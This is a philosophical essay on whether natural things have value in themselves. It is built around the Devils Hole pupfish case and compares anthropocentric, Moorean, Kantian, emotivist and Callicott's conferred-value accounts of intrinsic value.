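# Anthropocentric and Intrinsic Theories of Value: Can Things Have Value in Themselves?

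## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about whether anything outside human life matters for its own sake. On anthropocentric theories of value, a forest, a fish or a mountain is worth protecting because people benefit from it, for example by getting food, knowledge or pleasure. On the opposing theories, at least some living things, species or landscapes have value in themselves and would deserve protection even if nobody gained from it. The dispute has run through environmental philosophy since the field began in the early 1970s. It also matters in practice, because conservation takes money, land and water that people could put to other uses.

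### The pupfish of Devils Hole

The Devils Hole pupfish (*Cyprinodon diabolis*) grows to about an inch long and lives naturally only in a flooded limestone cavern in the Nevada desert. The entire wild population feeds and breeds mainly on one rock shelf of 215 square feet (Morales, *Inside Devils Hole*, U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service). In March 2025, divers found only about 20 fish, after earthquakes had sent waves through the cavern and washed algae and eggs off the shelf. Biologists released captive-raised fish into the pool, and on 10 October 2026 they counted 137 pupfish there, according to the National Park Service's *Rare Devils Hole Pupfish Count More Than Doubles Since Fall 2025*.

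Half a century earlier the threat came from a ranch. In 1968 the Cappaerts, who owned 12,000 acres nearby, began to pump groundwater from the same source that feeds the pool. By 1972 the water had dropped from 1.2 feet to 3.93 feet below a copper marker on the cavern wall, leaving much of the shelf dry and the fish with less room to spawn. But the ranch represented an investment of more than $7 million and employed more than 80 people, and Nevada's State Engineer had approved the Cappaerts' plans, finding that developing their land served the public interest. The federal government sued. A district judge forbade pumping that took the water more than 3 feet below the marker, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Cappaert v. United States* (1976).

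Edwin Pister, a fishery biologist with the California Department of Fish and Game, was one of the people who fought to save the fish. Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995) recounts how people kept asking him what good it was, including colleagues in his own department, most of whom worked to provide anglers with game fish. For years Pister tried to answer by finding a use for it. The fish was only the size of a thumb, too small to interest anglers or be eaten, but it could live in water several times saltier than the sea, so he suggested that studying its kidneys might help medicine. His real reason was that he felt a moral responsibility to save it, which was harder to explain. One listener told him, "When you start talking about morality and ethics, you lose me." Eventually Pister began to reply, "What good are you?"

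In *Fishes in the Desert*, Rolston (1991) looked for ways desert fishes might be useful and found some, though most were weak. If a desert fish died out, almost everything else in the American West would carry on as before. Anglers dislike most of these fishes or may not legally catch them, and hardly anyone travels to look at them (one American in four watches birds at least occasionally; for desert fish Rolston suggests fewer than one in four million). A sick fish can warn people that the water is failing, but once warned, they can do without the fish. The kidney research might come to something, but a related pupfish or even salmon would probably serve as well, and scientists could discard the species once they had learned what they wanted. Rolston allows that one benefit or another would justify saving about 95 percent of the desert fishes, though the figure is a rough guess. The argument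 about value in nature is largely about the rest, for which nobody can name a likely use.

Pister's counter-question points the questioner to a case that usefulness does not settle. Most people hope to be useful to their family and friends, but, as Callicott observes, someone who proved to be good for nothing would still claim a right to live. It is hard to deny, then, that the person who asks what the pupfish is good for already believes that at least one thing matters beyond its uses. This does not show that the pupfish matters in the same way, because the questioner can reply that people matter for their own sake and pupfish do not. Nothing Pister said refutes that reply, although anyone who gives it needs to justify the difference.

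In a radio obituary carried by WAER (2023), the environmental writer Elizabeth Kolbert remembered the retort as Pister's constant answer. But in his own account, *Species in a Bucket* (Natural History, 1993), Pister also gave an argument from prudence. After asking "What good are you?" he would add a maxim of Aldo Leopold, the American forester and conservationist, that intelligent tinkering begins with keeping every cog and wheel. An anthropocentrist can fully accept this argument, since it rests on the fact that people do not know which parts they will turn out to need.

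### Valuers, sources and bearers

A few terms distinguish such reasons. A *valuer* is a being that can care about something, want it or judge it good. Pister is clearly a valuer, but people disagree about whether lemurs or warblers are.

The *source* of a thing's value is whatever makes it valuable. If the pupfish is valuable because Pister and others care about it, the source is their caring. If it is valuable simply because it is alive, the source is a fact about the fish, and Pister's caring is at most a way of recognising that value.

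The *bearer* of value is the thing that has it, and people who agree that the pupfish should be saved may have different bearers in mind. A Devils Hole pupfish lives 10 to 14 months. No fish that was in the pool when the Supreme Court ruled was still alive two years later, so the ruling cannot have preserved any individual fish to this day. It may have preserved the species, or the pool with everything that lives in it. The same ambiguity arose one evening in August 1969, when Pister carried the survivors of another species, the Owens pupfish, across a marsh in two buckets. He recalls in the Natural History essay realizing that he was holding the existence of an entire species. The buckets also held a number of frightened or dying fish. Someone who thinks individual animals are the bearers of value would describe what was at risk that evening differently from someone who thinks species are,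 though both would have wanted the fish to cross safely.

*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has as a means to something else. A shovel has it because people can dig with it, and the pupfish has it if doctors can learn something from its kidneys. *Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. Most people think persons have final value, and many think happiness does. One thing can have both kinds. A teacher, for example, is useful to students and also has value for their own sake as a person.

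A being has *moral standing* if its interests or good must count, for its own sake, when we decide how to act. A child has moral standing. Smashing a neighbour's car is wrong because it wrongs the neighbour, not because the car has moral standing. Similarly, Rolston describes how one person can have a duty to another that concerns a species without having any duty to the species.

The legal protection of the pupfish's water follows that pattern. President Truman made Devils Hole part of a national monument in 1952, under a statute that protects "objects of historic or scientific interest". The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had thereby also reserved enough water to preserve the pool's scientific value. The district judge had found that the loss of the fish would mean "irreparable injury to the United States". On this reasoning the injured party was the nation, and no judge had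 to decide whether the fish mattered for its own sake.

Final value is closely related to moral standing, but a thing can have final value without having moral standing. Someone may think a great painting worth preserving for its own sake and still deny that it has interests to consider.

Four positions are named for how widely they extend this kind of concern. *Anthropocentrism*, unless qualified, is the view that only human beings and their states have final value. *Sentientism* extends moral standing or final value to all beings that can feel. *Biocentrism* extends it to all living things, and *ecocentrism* to species and ecosystems as well. At Devils Hole, a sentientist would ask whether a pupfish can suffer. A biocentrist would count the fish either way, along with the algae it eats. An ecocentrist would add the species and the pool's ecosystem. An anthropocentrist might support protecting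 all of these for the sake of the people who study them, admire them or may one day need them.

### How the dispute arose

The idea that nature exists for human use is at least as old as Aristotle. In the *Politics*, while discussing how households acquire property, he notes that nature provides newborn animals with food. He infers that plants likewise exist for the sake of animals, and animals for the sake of people. Since nature makes nothing in vain, he concludes, it must have made all animals for human beings. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant held that people have duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to a dog is wrong because it tends to harden a person towards other people. Korsgaard (2004) points out in *Fellow Creatures* that the remark about cruelty comes from his lectures on ethics, which survive as students' notes. Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks that Kant's own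 principles lead to obligations to animals, whatever he himself believed. In 1967 the historian Lynn White traced the environmental crisis to this inheritance, and above all to mainstream Jewish and Christian thought, which he read as setting human beings apart from nature and presenting the rest of creation as theirs to use. He found a possible antidote in minority traditions such as that of St Francis.

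Environmental ethics emerged as a branch of philosophy a few years later, almost simultaneously in the United States, Australia and Norway, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002). Leopold had already proposed in 1949 that people should judge their actions by whether they help keep the community of living things intact, stable and beautiful, but he left no systematic theory to support the claim, and philosophers now tried to supply one. In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have at least the legal standing that corporations have. The Australian philosopher Richard Routley used a story about the last person on Earth to argue in 1973 that traditional Western ethics amounts to human chauvinism. In 1975 Rolston defended a moral duty to protect species. These ideas met resistance from the start.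 Joel Feinberg replied to Stone in 1974 that only things with interests can have legal or moral standing, because to represent something is to represent its interests, and it was far from clear that a tree or a river has any. The same year, John Passmore doubted that anyone could simply replace an old moral tradition, and thought that a new attitude to nature would have to grow out of the existing one.

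### Three questions in one

Much of this literature came to turn on a single phrase. Callicott calls the search for intrinsic value in nature the defining problem of environmental ethics, because without such value the field would be nothing more than ordinary ethics between human beings, applied to forests and rivers. But to ask whether natural things have intrinsic value, or whether things can have value in themselves, is to ask at least three questions at once:

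- Does anything non-human matter for its own sake?
- Does a thing's value rest only on its own properties, and not on its relations to other things?
- Could value exist if there were no valuers?

A person can say yes to one of these and no to another. Callicott proposes to base environmental ethics on the human capacity to value things such as the pupfish for what they are, regardless of their use to us. In his view, the fish matters for its own sake, but its value comes from people. Someone else might value the pupfish for its own sake partly because it lives in only one pool. That fact concerns how the pupfish relates to the rest of the world, so a biologist could not discover it by examining a single specimen.

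## Three meanings of "intrinsic value"

Each of these questions corresponds to a different sense of "intrinsic value". In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) distinguished the three senses and argued that many arguments in environmental ethics go wrong by switching from one to another. One sense is *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake. Another is *Moorean intrinsic value*, named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. This is the value a thing has solely because of its intrinsic properties, those it has apart from its relations to other things. The third is *objective value*, which a thing has whatever any valuer thinks or feels about it.

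According to O'Neill, an environmental ethic in the basic sense requires only that non-human things have final value. The claim that pupfish matter for their own sake is an ethical one, while the claim that their value is objective concerns the status of ethical judgements. A person can accept either claim without the other. Callicott, for example, holds that pupfish matter for their own sake but that their value comes from people. Someone else may hold that value is objective but that only human beings have it.

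This slide is easy to make, and O'Neill finds it in the historian Donald Worster, who divides people into those who believe that nature's order has a value humans did not bestow and those who see nature as a storehouse of resources. Callicott fits neither group. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, distinguishes the meanings a little differently. Morrow's "weak" sense is neutral about moral standing and the nature of value, while one "strong" sense involves moral standing and another involves objective value.

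### Moore's definition and the isolation test

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, tried to work out what people want when they insist that goodness is objective. He noticed that one objective account of goodness would not satisfy them. Suppose "better" meant "fitter to survive", so that one type of human being is better than another if evolution tends to increase its numbers and reduce the other's. This account is objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. But under other circumstances or other laws of nature, the losing type would win and would then be the better one. Moore thought that people who call goodness objective would dislike this account as much as the view that goodness depends on our attitudes, because both allow the very same kind of thing to be better in one setting and worse in another.

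He therefore defined a kind of value as intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". It follows that a thing cannot have such value in some circumstances and lack it, or have less of it, in others, and that anything exactly like it must have just as much. Two separate things can be exactly alike, but not if they differ in size or degree, as a loud sound and a soft one do. So if two pupfish are exactly alike, they have the same Moorean intrinsic value, even if one is the last of its species and the other lives among thousands.

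In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore had already suggested a way to look for such value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he advised people to consider which things they would judge to be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". He used a similar test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in this way. Hedonism implies that a world containing only pleasure is better than a world with knowledge, love, beauty and slightly less pleasure, and he found that absurd.

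Applying the isolation test to a Devils Hole pupfish means imagining a universe that contains only one pupfish and enough water and algae to keep it alive. No doctor will study its kidneys and no biologist will count it, but it still has its colour and shape, its working body, and whatever it can feel. Anyone who still thinks this universe is better than one with only the water and algae thinks the fish has Moorean intrinsic value. A sentientist would probably agree only if the fish can enjoy something. A biocentrist might agree because it is alive, and an anthropocentrist would see no reason to. The test helps people find out what they value the fish for, but it gives them no way to settle a disagreement.

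The isolation test also works poorly for rarity, because anything alone in the universe is as rare as it could be. Moore's condition about exact likeness is more useful here, since a rare fish and a common one can be exactly alike.

Moore believed that whatever has intrinsic value in his sense must have it objectively. O'Neill replies that Moore is right if "depends solely" rules out any role for valuers. But the phrase can also be read to allow that a person could confer value on things solely because of what those things are like in themselves. Langton (2007) also argues, against Moore, that something can be intrinsically valuable but only subjectively so.

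### Can everything be merely a means?

An old argument, which goes back at least to Aristotle, aims to show that something must have final value. Suppose someone asks why it is good to help people in need. One might answer that it meets their needs, and that this is good because it gives them pleasure. Asked what is good about pleasure, one might say that it just is. The argument generalises from such conversations:

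1. Some things are good as means.
2. A thing that is good as a means owes that goodness to something else that is good.
3. This chain of borrowed goodness cannot go on for ever.
4. So something is good for its own sake.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley rejected this argument in 1965. He denied that borrowed value presupposes anything with value of its own, and held that all value is borrowed. He was developing an idea of the pragmatist John Dewey, who thought it was a mistake to draw up a timeless list of ends, because the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and an end in one context is a means in the next. Beardsley added that even if something did have value in its own right, we could not know it, so that value could play no part in our reasoning.

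The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Beardsley overreaches. Something may have intrinsic value even if we cannot know whether anything does. And even if nothing has it, something might have had it, in which case the concept is legitimate. This seems right, but it does not defend the regress argument. To show that the chain must end, one still has to hold that if every good thing got its goodness from another, nothing would explain why any of them was good. Many people find that compelling, though Beardsley did not.

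Even if the argument succeeds, it proves less than its users have often supposed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, point out that it establishes final value, not Moorean intrinsic value. The chain ends with something good for its own sake, but that thing might be good because of its relations to other things. Value that depends on relations does not start a similar chain, because the things it depends on need not be good themselves. A valley might be valuable partly because it is a hundred miles from a road, even though that distance is not itself good. The argument also leaves open what the chain ends with, so an anthropocentrist can accept every step and hold that it ends with human happiness.

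### Korsgaard's two distinctions

People usually contrast "intrinsic" value with "instrumental" value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argues that this contrast conflates two distinctions. One is between final value, which a thing has as an end, and instrumental value, which it has as a means. The other is between intrinsic value and *extrinsic value*, which a thing has because of its relation to something else. Instrumental value is one sort of extrinsic value, but there are others, such as the value a part has because it contributes to a valuable whole. Once the two distinctions are separated, something could be good as an end and yet owe its goodness to something outside it.

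Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one, so they do not want the coat merely as a means to warmth. They may list it among the things they hope to have in life, along with travel and peace of mind. Yet nobody would care about coats if people did not get cold. On this view, the coat is valuable for its own sake, but only if it is also useful.

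The older pairing is still common in conservation. The Nature Futures Framework, a scenario-planning tool adopted by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, places intrinsic, instrumental and relational value at the corners of a triangle. *Conceptualizing irreconcilable disagreements in the nature futures framework* (2026) questions whether a smooth gradient between the intrinsic and instrumental corners makes sense.

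Korsgaard also argued that value must be extrinsic if it comes from people's interests or choices. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this is a mistake, and they compare value to the legality of a chess move. Whether a move is legal depends on the position of the pieces, but the position makes it legal only because people have adopted certain rules. In the same way, a fish might be valuable because a person cares about it, while the features the person values it for, such as its shape and colour, all belong to the fish. Its value would then have a source outside the fish but still be intrinsic in the sense that it rests on the fish's own features. To show that final value can be extrinsic, one needs a case in which people value a thing for its own sake *because of* its relations.

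### The pen, the dress and the rare fish

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen was once a means to the great good of freeing enslaved people, but it no longer serves that purpose. Kagan suggests that because of this history the pen now has value for its own sake, and that destroying it would make the world poorer. A pen exactly like it that had stayed in Lincoln's drawer would not have this value, so the value cannot be intrinsic in Moore's sense.

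Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One might object that people value it only as a means to an indirect connection with someone they admire. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress, but it doesn't follow that they value it as a means to one. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no one has touched it, and that could keep this value for people who could never go there.

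A rare species seems to fit the same pattern. If biologists found Devils Hole pupfish in a thousand other springs, the fish in the original pool would not change, but someone who treasured them partly for living in only one place might treasure them less. Beardsley drew the opposite lesson from a rare stamp. The Post Office could destroy its value by printing a few hundred million more, without altering the stamp itself, so he concluded that it was never valuable for its own sake. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, he assumes that final value must depend only on what a thing is like in itself, which is the point in dispute.

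They take another doubt more seriously and admit that it is fair. Michael Zimmerman, a defender of Moore's approach, asks why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters does not. But one can ask the same about intrinsic features, for instance why being alive should give a fish final value when weighing half a gram does not. Only a theory about what is actually good could answer either question. The examples show that it makes sense to value a thing for its own sake because of its relations, but not that anyone is right to value rarity in this way.

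Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, argues that the pen and the dress do not even have final value. On one common account, a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. But as Kagan describes it, the pen matters because of what it helped to bring about, which matters because freedom is valuable. The dress matters because of Diana's life, and would not have the same value if she had been a villain. Tucker concludes that these objects have sentimental value, which is real but is always value *for* someone, so it is not the kind that would make the world as a whole richer.

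In a footnote, however, Tucker concedes that it is unclear how the argument would apply to O'Neill's example of nature untouched by human hands, though he is confident that another reply is available. This exception matters for environmental ethics. The untouched forest does not seem to derive its value from anything else that is valuable, and neither does a species that is valuable because it is the only one of its kind. These natural examples may therefore support Korsgaard's distinction better than the famous pen does.

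### Things or states of affairs

A Moorean can also resist such examples by saying that the value belongs to a *state of affairs* (a way things are) rather than to the pen. Here, the state of affairs is that the pen Lincoln used still exists. Lincoln's use of the pen is not an intrinsic feature of the pen, but it is part of this state. The state would therefore have its value because of what it contains, as Moore's definition requires. Likewise, the value of a wilderness would be the value of there being a wilderness that people have left alone.

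Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this gets the order of explanation wrong. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that the right state is always easy to find. A person may cherish Diana's dress without believing that the world is better for having the dress in it. The good state might be that the dress exists, or that it goes on existing now that it does. Or perhaps no state is good here, and it would merely be bad if someone destroyed the dress on purpose.

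They suspect that philosophers look for valuable states because they assume that to be valuable is to be worth preferring or promoting. On that assumption, only states can be valuable, because people always prefer or promote some state of affairs. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, for example, prefers eating the apple. But people also love, admire, respect and protect things themselves, such as a person, a dress or a forest. If these responses to value are just as fitting, philosophers lose their main reason for treating the value of every thing as the value of a state.

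In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker defends the older concept by questioning what its rival, "final value", means. If it means only the value something has neither as a means nor as a part, it covers too much, including whatever makes someone a good tennis player. If it means value as an end, only states of affairs can have it, because a person can aim to talk to Lucy or to learn from her, but Lucy herself cannot be a goal. If a state seems valuable only under some condition, one can always include that condition in a wider state. Suppose a friendship is good only if it makes the two friends happy. Then the good thing is their happy friendship, and adding the value of the friendship as well would be double counting.

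The last meaning is ultimate value, which a thing does not get from the value of anything else. Tucker allows that objects might have it, since the worry about double counting may not be decisive. He argues that it would still be less important than the value of states of affairs, because theorists of value mainly want to compare lives, outcomes and worlds, which consist of such states. Tucker thinks that if an object's ultimate value only gives people a duty to respect the object, that value belongs to the study of obligation and not to the theory of value.

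This is a strong defence of Moorean value for ranking outcomes, but a weaker answer to someone who wants to know how to treat a forest. That person does not have to add the forest's value to the value of the state in which it exists, and so does not have to count anything twice.

### The argument from rarity

These distinctions are enough to expose a bad argument about conservation. Conservationists often give special priority to rare species and habitats, but some philosophers have argued that rarity can have no place in an environmental ethic. O'Neill sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

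1. Anyone who accepts an environmental ethic must believe that things in nature have intrinsic value.
2. The value that an object has because of its relations to other things, such as its rarity, cannot be intrinsic value.
3. So the value that an object has because of its relations has no place in an environmental ethic.

The opening premise is plausible if "intrinsic value" means final value, because an environmental ethic says that some natural things matter for their own sake. The premise about rarity is true if the phrase means Moorean intrinsic value, because a thing's rarity depends on how many others like it exist. But the conclusion follows only if the phrase means the same thing throughout. If that meaning is final value, the premise about rarity needs a defence, and the cases of the wilderness and the unique species count against it. If it is Moorean intrinsic value, the opening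 premise is false, since people can value natural things for their own sake without thinking that this value rests on intrinsic properties alone.

A thing's value can depend on a relation without depending on the thing's use to somebody, and part of the argument's appeal comes from assuming otherwise. O'Neill separates three cases, each narrower than the one before: value that depends on a relation to anything at all, value that depends on a relation to human beings, and value that consists in being useful to human beings. When the naturalist John Muir opposed a dam in California's Hetch Hetchy valley, he argued that wild mountain parks should be free of all marks of human work. Such a place is valuable because people are absent from it, which is a relation to people but not a way of being useful to them.

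A Moorean who thinks that states of affairs bear value can also accommodate rarity, because the state in which a one-of-a-kind species survives includes the fact that there is only one. So the argument from rarity fails even for those who accept Tucker's defence of Moore, though rarity may still not matter.

### Value that is objective but extrinsic

Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, goes further and proposes that most value in nature depends on relations but not on what anyone thinks. In Green's view, environmentalists wanted objective value but mistakenly called it intrinsic. In the 1970s, Cape Barren geese were in danger of extinction, and it was extremely important to protect each breeding pair. Some twenty years later, there were so many that they were sometimes a nuisance, and in some circumstances killing a few might be better for the environment. The geese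 themselves were no different, and neither judgement was just a matter of taste.

Green makes the same point about whole species. In Australia the cane toad threatens many native animals, so its presence there is bad. But if a prolific beetle were overrunning every environment on Earth and only cane toads ate it, the toad would be immensely valuable. She also corrects a slip by O'Neill, who sometimes treats "not merely a means to human ends" as if it meant "not merely a means". If a marsh is a means to the survival of birds and frogs, it has instrumental value that does not depend on human purposes.

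Green's examples of the geese and the toad show that decisions about *what to protect* depend heavily on circumstances, but Green also needs final value to vary with circumstances, and the examples leave that open. When only a few pairs of geese were left, each was vital as a means to the survival of the species. That can explain why protecting them became more urgent even if the final value of a goose never changed. Similarly, if a town has only one doctor left, it becomes more important to keep that doctor alive, but the doctor does not matter more as a person. In the case of the toad, a Moorean can say that a toad's life is good in itself but that its effects in Australia are so bad that people should still prevent it.

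Green is uneasy about treating all value as extrinsic. If human beings judged themselves as they judge the cane toad, they might conclude that their own flourishing is bad, because it harms so many other species. She therefore suggests that the biosphere may have intrinsic value, and that people and other species are valuable to the extent that they contribute to it. But this view would give no value to Antarctic deserts or rock formations that do nothing for the biosphere's health. She also thinks the value of beautiful rocks may depend on creatures who can appreciate them. She ends by doubting her own view, because it gives too little weight to human beings and to the higher animals as individuals.

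### Value to promote and value to respect

The two sides in the dispute over pens and states of affairs may partly be talking about different things. Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, argues that philosophers have been using the phrase "intrinsic value" for two concepts. Some want to know what makes a life, an outcome or a world better, while others want to know how people ought to treat a person, an animal or a thing.

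Philosophers need Moorean value to rank outcomes. It typically belongs to states of affairs, comes in degrees, and can be positive or negative. More of it makes the world better, other things being equal, so there is reason to promote it. To say how someone or something should be treated, philosophers need what Bradley calls Kantian value. This typically belongs to persons or other concrete beings, and the fitting response is to respect them. On the usual view, no person has more of it than another, and nobody has a negative amount. Respect for humanity does not require bringing as many humans as possible into existence.

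Bradley supports the division with an imaginary woman, Jane, who could be mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years, or extremely unhappy for ten years. These states differ greatly in value, but Jane is equally present in all three, so the differences cannot come from the value of Jane herself. Her value also does not depend on how happy she is. Bradley concludes that Jane and the states have different kinds of value, although the two may be connected, since her happiness might not make the world better if she did not matter. Lincoln's pen may be a similar case, since perhaps people ought to treat it with special care even if its existence does not make the world better.

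Kantian value is close to moral standing but can be broader. Some philosophers in this tradition, including Elizabeth Anderson, extend it to paintings, which have no interests to consider. It can also cover more living things than Kant allowed. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan says that animals and people have equal "inherent value", which forbids treating them as mere resources, and he distinguishes this from the value of their experiences. The biocentrist Paul Taylor says that every living thing has "inherent worth", meaning both that it deserves moral consideration and that it is good for its life to go well. Bradley reads the first part of this definition as Kantian value and the second as Moorean value. He does not claim to have shown that anything has either kind, or which matters more in deciding how to act.

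Steyn (2024), in *Nature's Intrinsic Value*, uses Bradley's division to sort theories in environmental ethics, and suggests that it helps explain why people's intuitions about culling differ. Suppose goats on an island are eating the last plants of a rare species, which can be saved only by shooting the goats. Someone thinking in terms of Moorean value will compare the outcomes, and may favour the cull if the plants' survival is worth more than what the goats lose. Someone who believes each goat has Kantian value will object to killing it to increase total value. The division does not resolve the conflict. A Moorean may also accept limits on what people may do to bring about good outcomes, and someone who thinks species command respect in their own right may feel bound to protect the plants as well as the goats.

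## Where value comes from and which things have it

Everyone who might argue about shooting the goats is a human being, and so was everyone who argued about the pupfish. Some people take facts like these to show that only human beings can matter for their own sake. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Only human beings value things.
2. A thing has value only if someone values it.
3. So human beings are the source of all value.
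4. So only human beings and their states have final value.

Many philosophers reject one or both premises. But even if both are true, the argument fails at its last step, because the source of value need not be the only thing that has value. People might do all the valuing and still value a fish or a forest for its own sake, just as they draw all maps, most of which show other things.

One could try to repair the argument by adding that people value only human beings and their states for their own sake. On this view, someone who seems to value a forest for itself really values the pleasure of walking in it or of knowing it is there. But people often care about things they will never experience. O'Neill mentions the wish that one's great-grandchildren live in a world without poverty. Someone with this wish expects to be dead by then, and a comforting false belief about the future would not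 give them what they want. If people can care about their descendants in this way, it is hard to see why they could not care about a forest in the same way.

Some critics of environmental ethics, including H. J. McCloskey, deny that nature has intrinsic value because they deny that anything has objective value. This is the same slide that O'Neill found in Worster. Believing in objective value does not settle the matter in nature's favour either. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought that goodness was objective, but he also thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. Moore allowed that a world without human beings might have some value, though very little. The questions of where value comes from and what has it therefore allow four combinations:

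| | Only human beings and their states have final value | Some non-human things have final value too |
|---|---|---|
| Value depends on valuers | Someone who thinks that moral judgements express feelings, and who cheers only for human happiness | Someone who thinks that moral judgements express feelings, and who cheers for rainforests; Callicott |
| Value does not depend on valuers | A version of Ross's view that counts only human minds | Rolston |

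Ross's view does not quite fit the table, because he found value in the states of conscious beings generally, which could include a dog's contentment.

### Theories on which value depends on valuers

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume compared virtue and vice to sounds, heat and cold, which on the science of his day "are not qualities in objects, but perceptions in the mind". He thought the mind tends to treat its own feelings as qualities of the things around it. For example, someone who sees a spring pumped dry feels dismay, and then takes the badness to be in the cracked mud. J. L. Mackie later called this *projection*. On this theory, nature can have final value in the same sense as anything else, because people can have such feelings about a spring as well as about a person.

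*Emotivists* hold that calling something good expresses approval and encourages others to approve, rather than stating a fact. According to the American emotivist Charles Stevenson, people who call a thing intrinsically good approve of it as an end and try to make their hearers do the same. O'Neill writes approval as H! (for "hurrah") and disapproval as B! (for "boo"). An emotivist can hold H! (the existence of natural ecosystems) and B! (the destruction of natural ecosystems by humans). Emotivism doesn't limit what people can approve of, so they can approve even of rainforests that will outlast the human species.

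More recent *expressivists*, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, give a fuller account of the attitude. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, in *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?*, describe it as accepting a norm. People who judge an act wrong intend to avoid it, encourage others to avoid it, and tend to feel anger or guilt when someone does it. This account also leaves room for forests to have final value, since judging that a forest has it means valuing the forest for its own sake or accepting norms that require people to do so.

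*Constructivists* think that moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on what people accept, or would accept under certain conditions. On one version, a person's claim that a forest has final value is true if, after making all their beliefs and values coherent, they would accept norms that require valuing the forest for its own sake. This allows nature to have final value but does not guarantee it, since some people might end up caring only about human welfare. Other constructivists base morality on an agreement among those who can deliberate about it. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin doubt that such a theory can support duties owed directly to fish or trees, which cannot deliberate. They therefore reject O'Neill's claim that theories about the nature of value leave every ethical view open.

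Hume's comparison with heat and sound can also support the conclusion that value belongs to things. O'Neill sets out a *dispositional* theory of this kind, which John McDowell and others have developed. Grass is green if it would look green to an ideal observer in ideal conditions. It stays green when nobody is looking, and would still be green in a country where everyone was blind. Similarly, a forest is good if it would win the moral approval of an ideal observer in ideal conditions, even if nobody ever sees it. So nature has final value if such an observer would approve of it for its own sake. Whether the observer would approve depends on what makes an observer ideal. An observer who sympathizes with every living thing will approve of more things than an observer who sympathizes only with human beings, and it is hard to choose between them without already having a view about what matters.

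O'Neill doubts that the dispositional theory and Hume's really disagree about value. On both, one cannot explain what goodness is without mentioning how valuers would respond. The dispute is about whether such a property deserves to be called real. The dispositional theory does show that "value depends on valuers" can mean two things, because on this theory value depends on how possible valuers would respond but does not require actual valuers.

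In 1985 Callicott suggested that even position and velocity are potentialities that an observer makes actual, as quantum physics seemed to show, and that value might be real in the same way. O'Neill thinks arguments of this kind fail at every stage. They rely on one interpretation of quantum mechanics among many, and even that interpretation may not imply that all properties depend on observers. If all properties did depend on observers, this would hardly show that value is objective.

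### Callicott's theory of conferred value

In his 1995 paper, Callicott works within a view he traces to Descartes, which divides the world into subjects, who think and feel, and objects, which do not. A billiard ball has its mass whatever anyone thinks of it, but value comes from something subjects do. For Callicott, "value" is first a verb and only derivatively a noun. On his account, nature has intrinsic value when someone values it for its own sake, and nothing would be valuable if there were no subjects to value it.

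Valuing, in Callicott's sense, is an attitude directed at something. It need not be a feeling, and people can have it without noticing. His example is an unfaithful husband who does not realise that he loves his wife until she leaves him. Callicott therefore rejects Rolston's suggestion that his opponents treat value like a tickle, which exists only while someone feels it.

People also have reasons for what they value. Suppose a gardener is about to smash a cracked pitcher and mix the pieces into her soil. A friend gives her a reason to value it as a vase by pointing out that it would still hold dried flowers. Callicott thinks people can also give one another reasons to value things for their own sake. In his view, Abraham Lincoln and other abolitionists did this for enslaved people, Tom Regan has done it for animals, and environmental philosophers should do it for nature.

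Callicott chose this theory partly because it covers species and ecosystems. Many rival theories start from beings that strive to preserve themselves, so they apply most easily to individual organisms. But conservationists seldom worry about the welfare of individual insects or shrubs, while they care about species, ecosystems, the oceans and the atmosphere. Callicott's theory can cover an ocean because people can value it, even though it cannot value itself. The blogger KBJ (2008), in *J. Baird Callicott on Value*, quotes a 1980 version of the argument: if people can value one another for their own sakes, they can value land in the same way.

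In *The Moral Worth of Creatures*, Benzoni (2009) describes the resulting value as *anthropogenic* (produced by human beings) but not anthropocentric. Callicott himself has called it "truncated" intrinsic value, because people value a thing for itself although it has no value in itself.

Callicott's talk of reasons creates some difficulty for this theory. If there was a good reason to value the pupfish before anyone took an interest in it, the fish was already *worth* valuing, and many people would say that this is what being valuable means. Callicott could reply that the reason appeals to concerns people already have, as the friend's remark about the pitcher appeals to the gardener's liking for flowers. But then someone without such concerns has no reason to value the fish.

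### If people stopped caring

If people give the pupfish its final value, it seems they can also take it away. Suppose in a hundred years nobody cares about desert fish except as a curiosity for tourists. On Callicott's theory, the fish would then have no final value, so people who let the pool run dry for a more profitable attraction would not be overlooking any such value. Benzoni raises the same problem about differences between cultures. One culture may value only members of the clan for their own sake, another all human beings, and another all living things. If value comes from valuing, each culture seems to be right about what has value for it, and none can correct the others.

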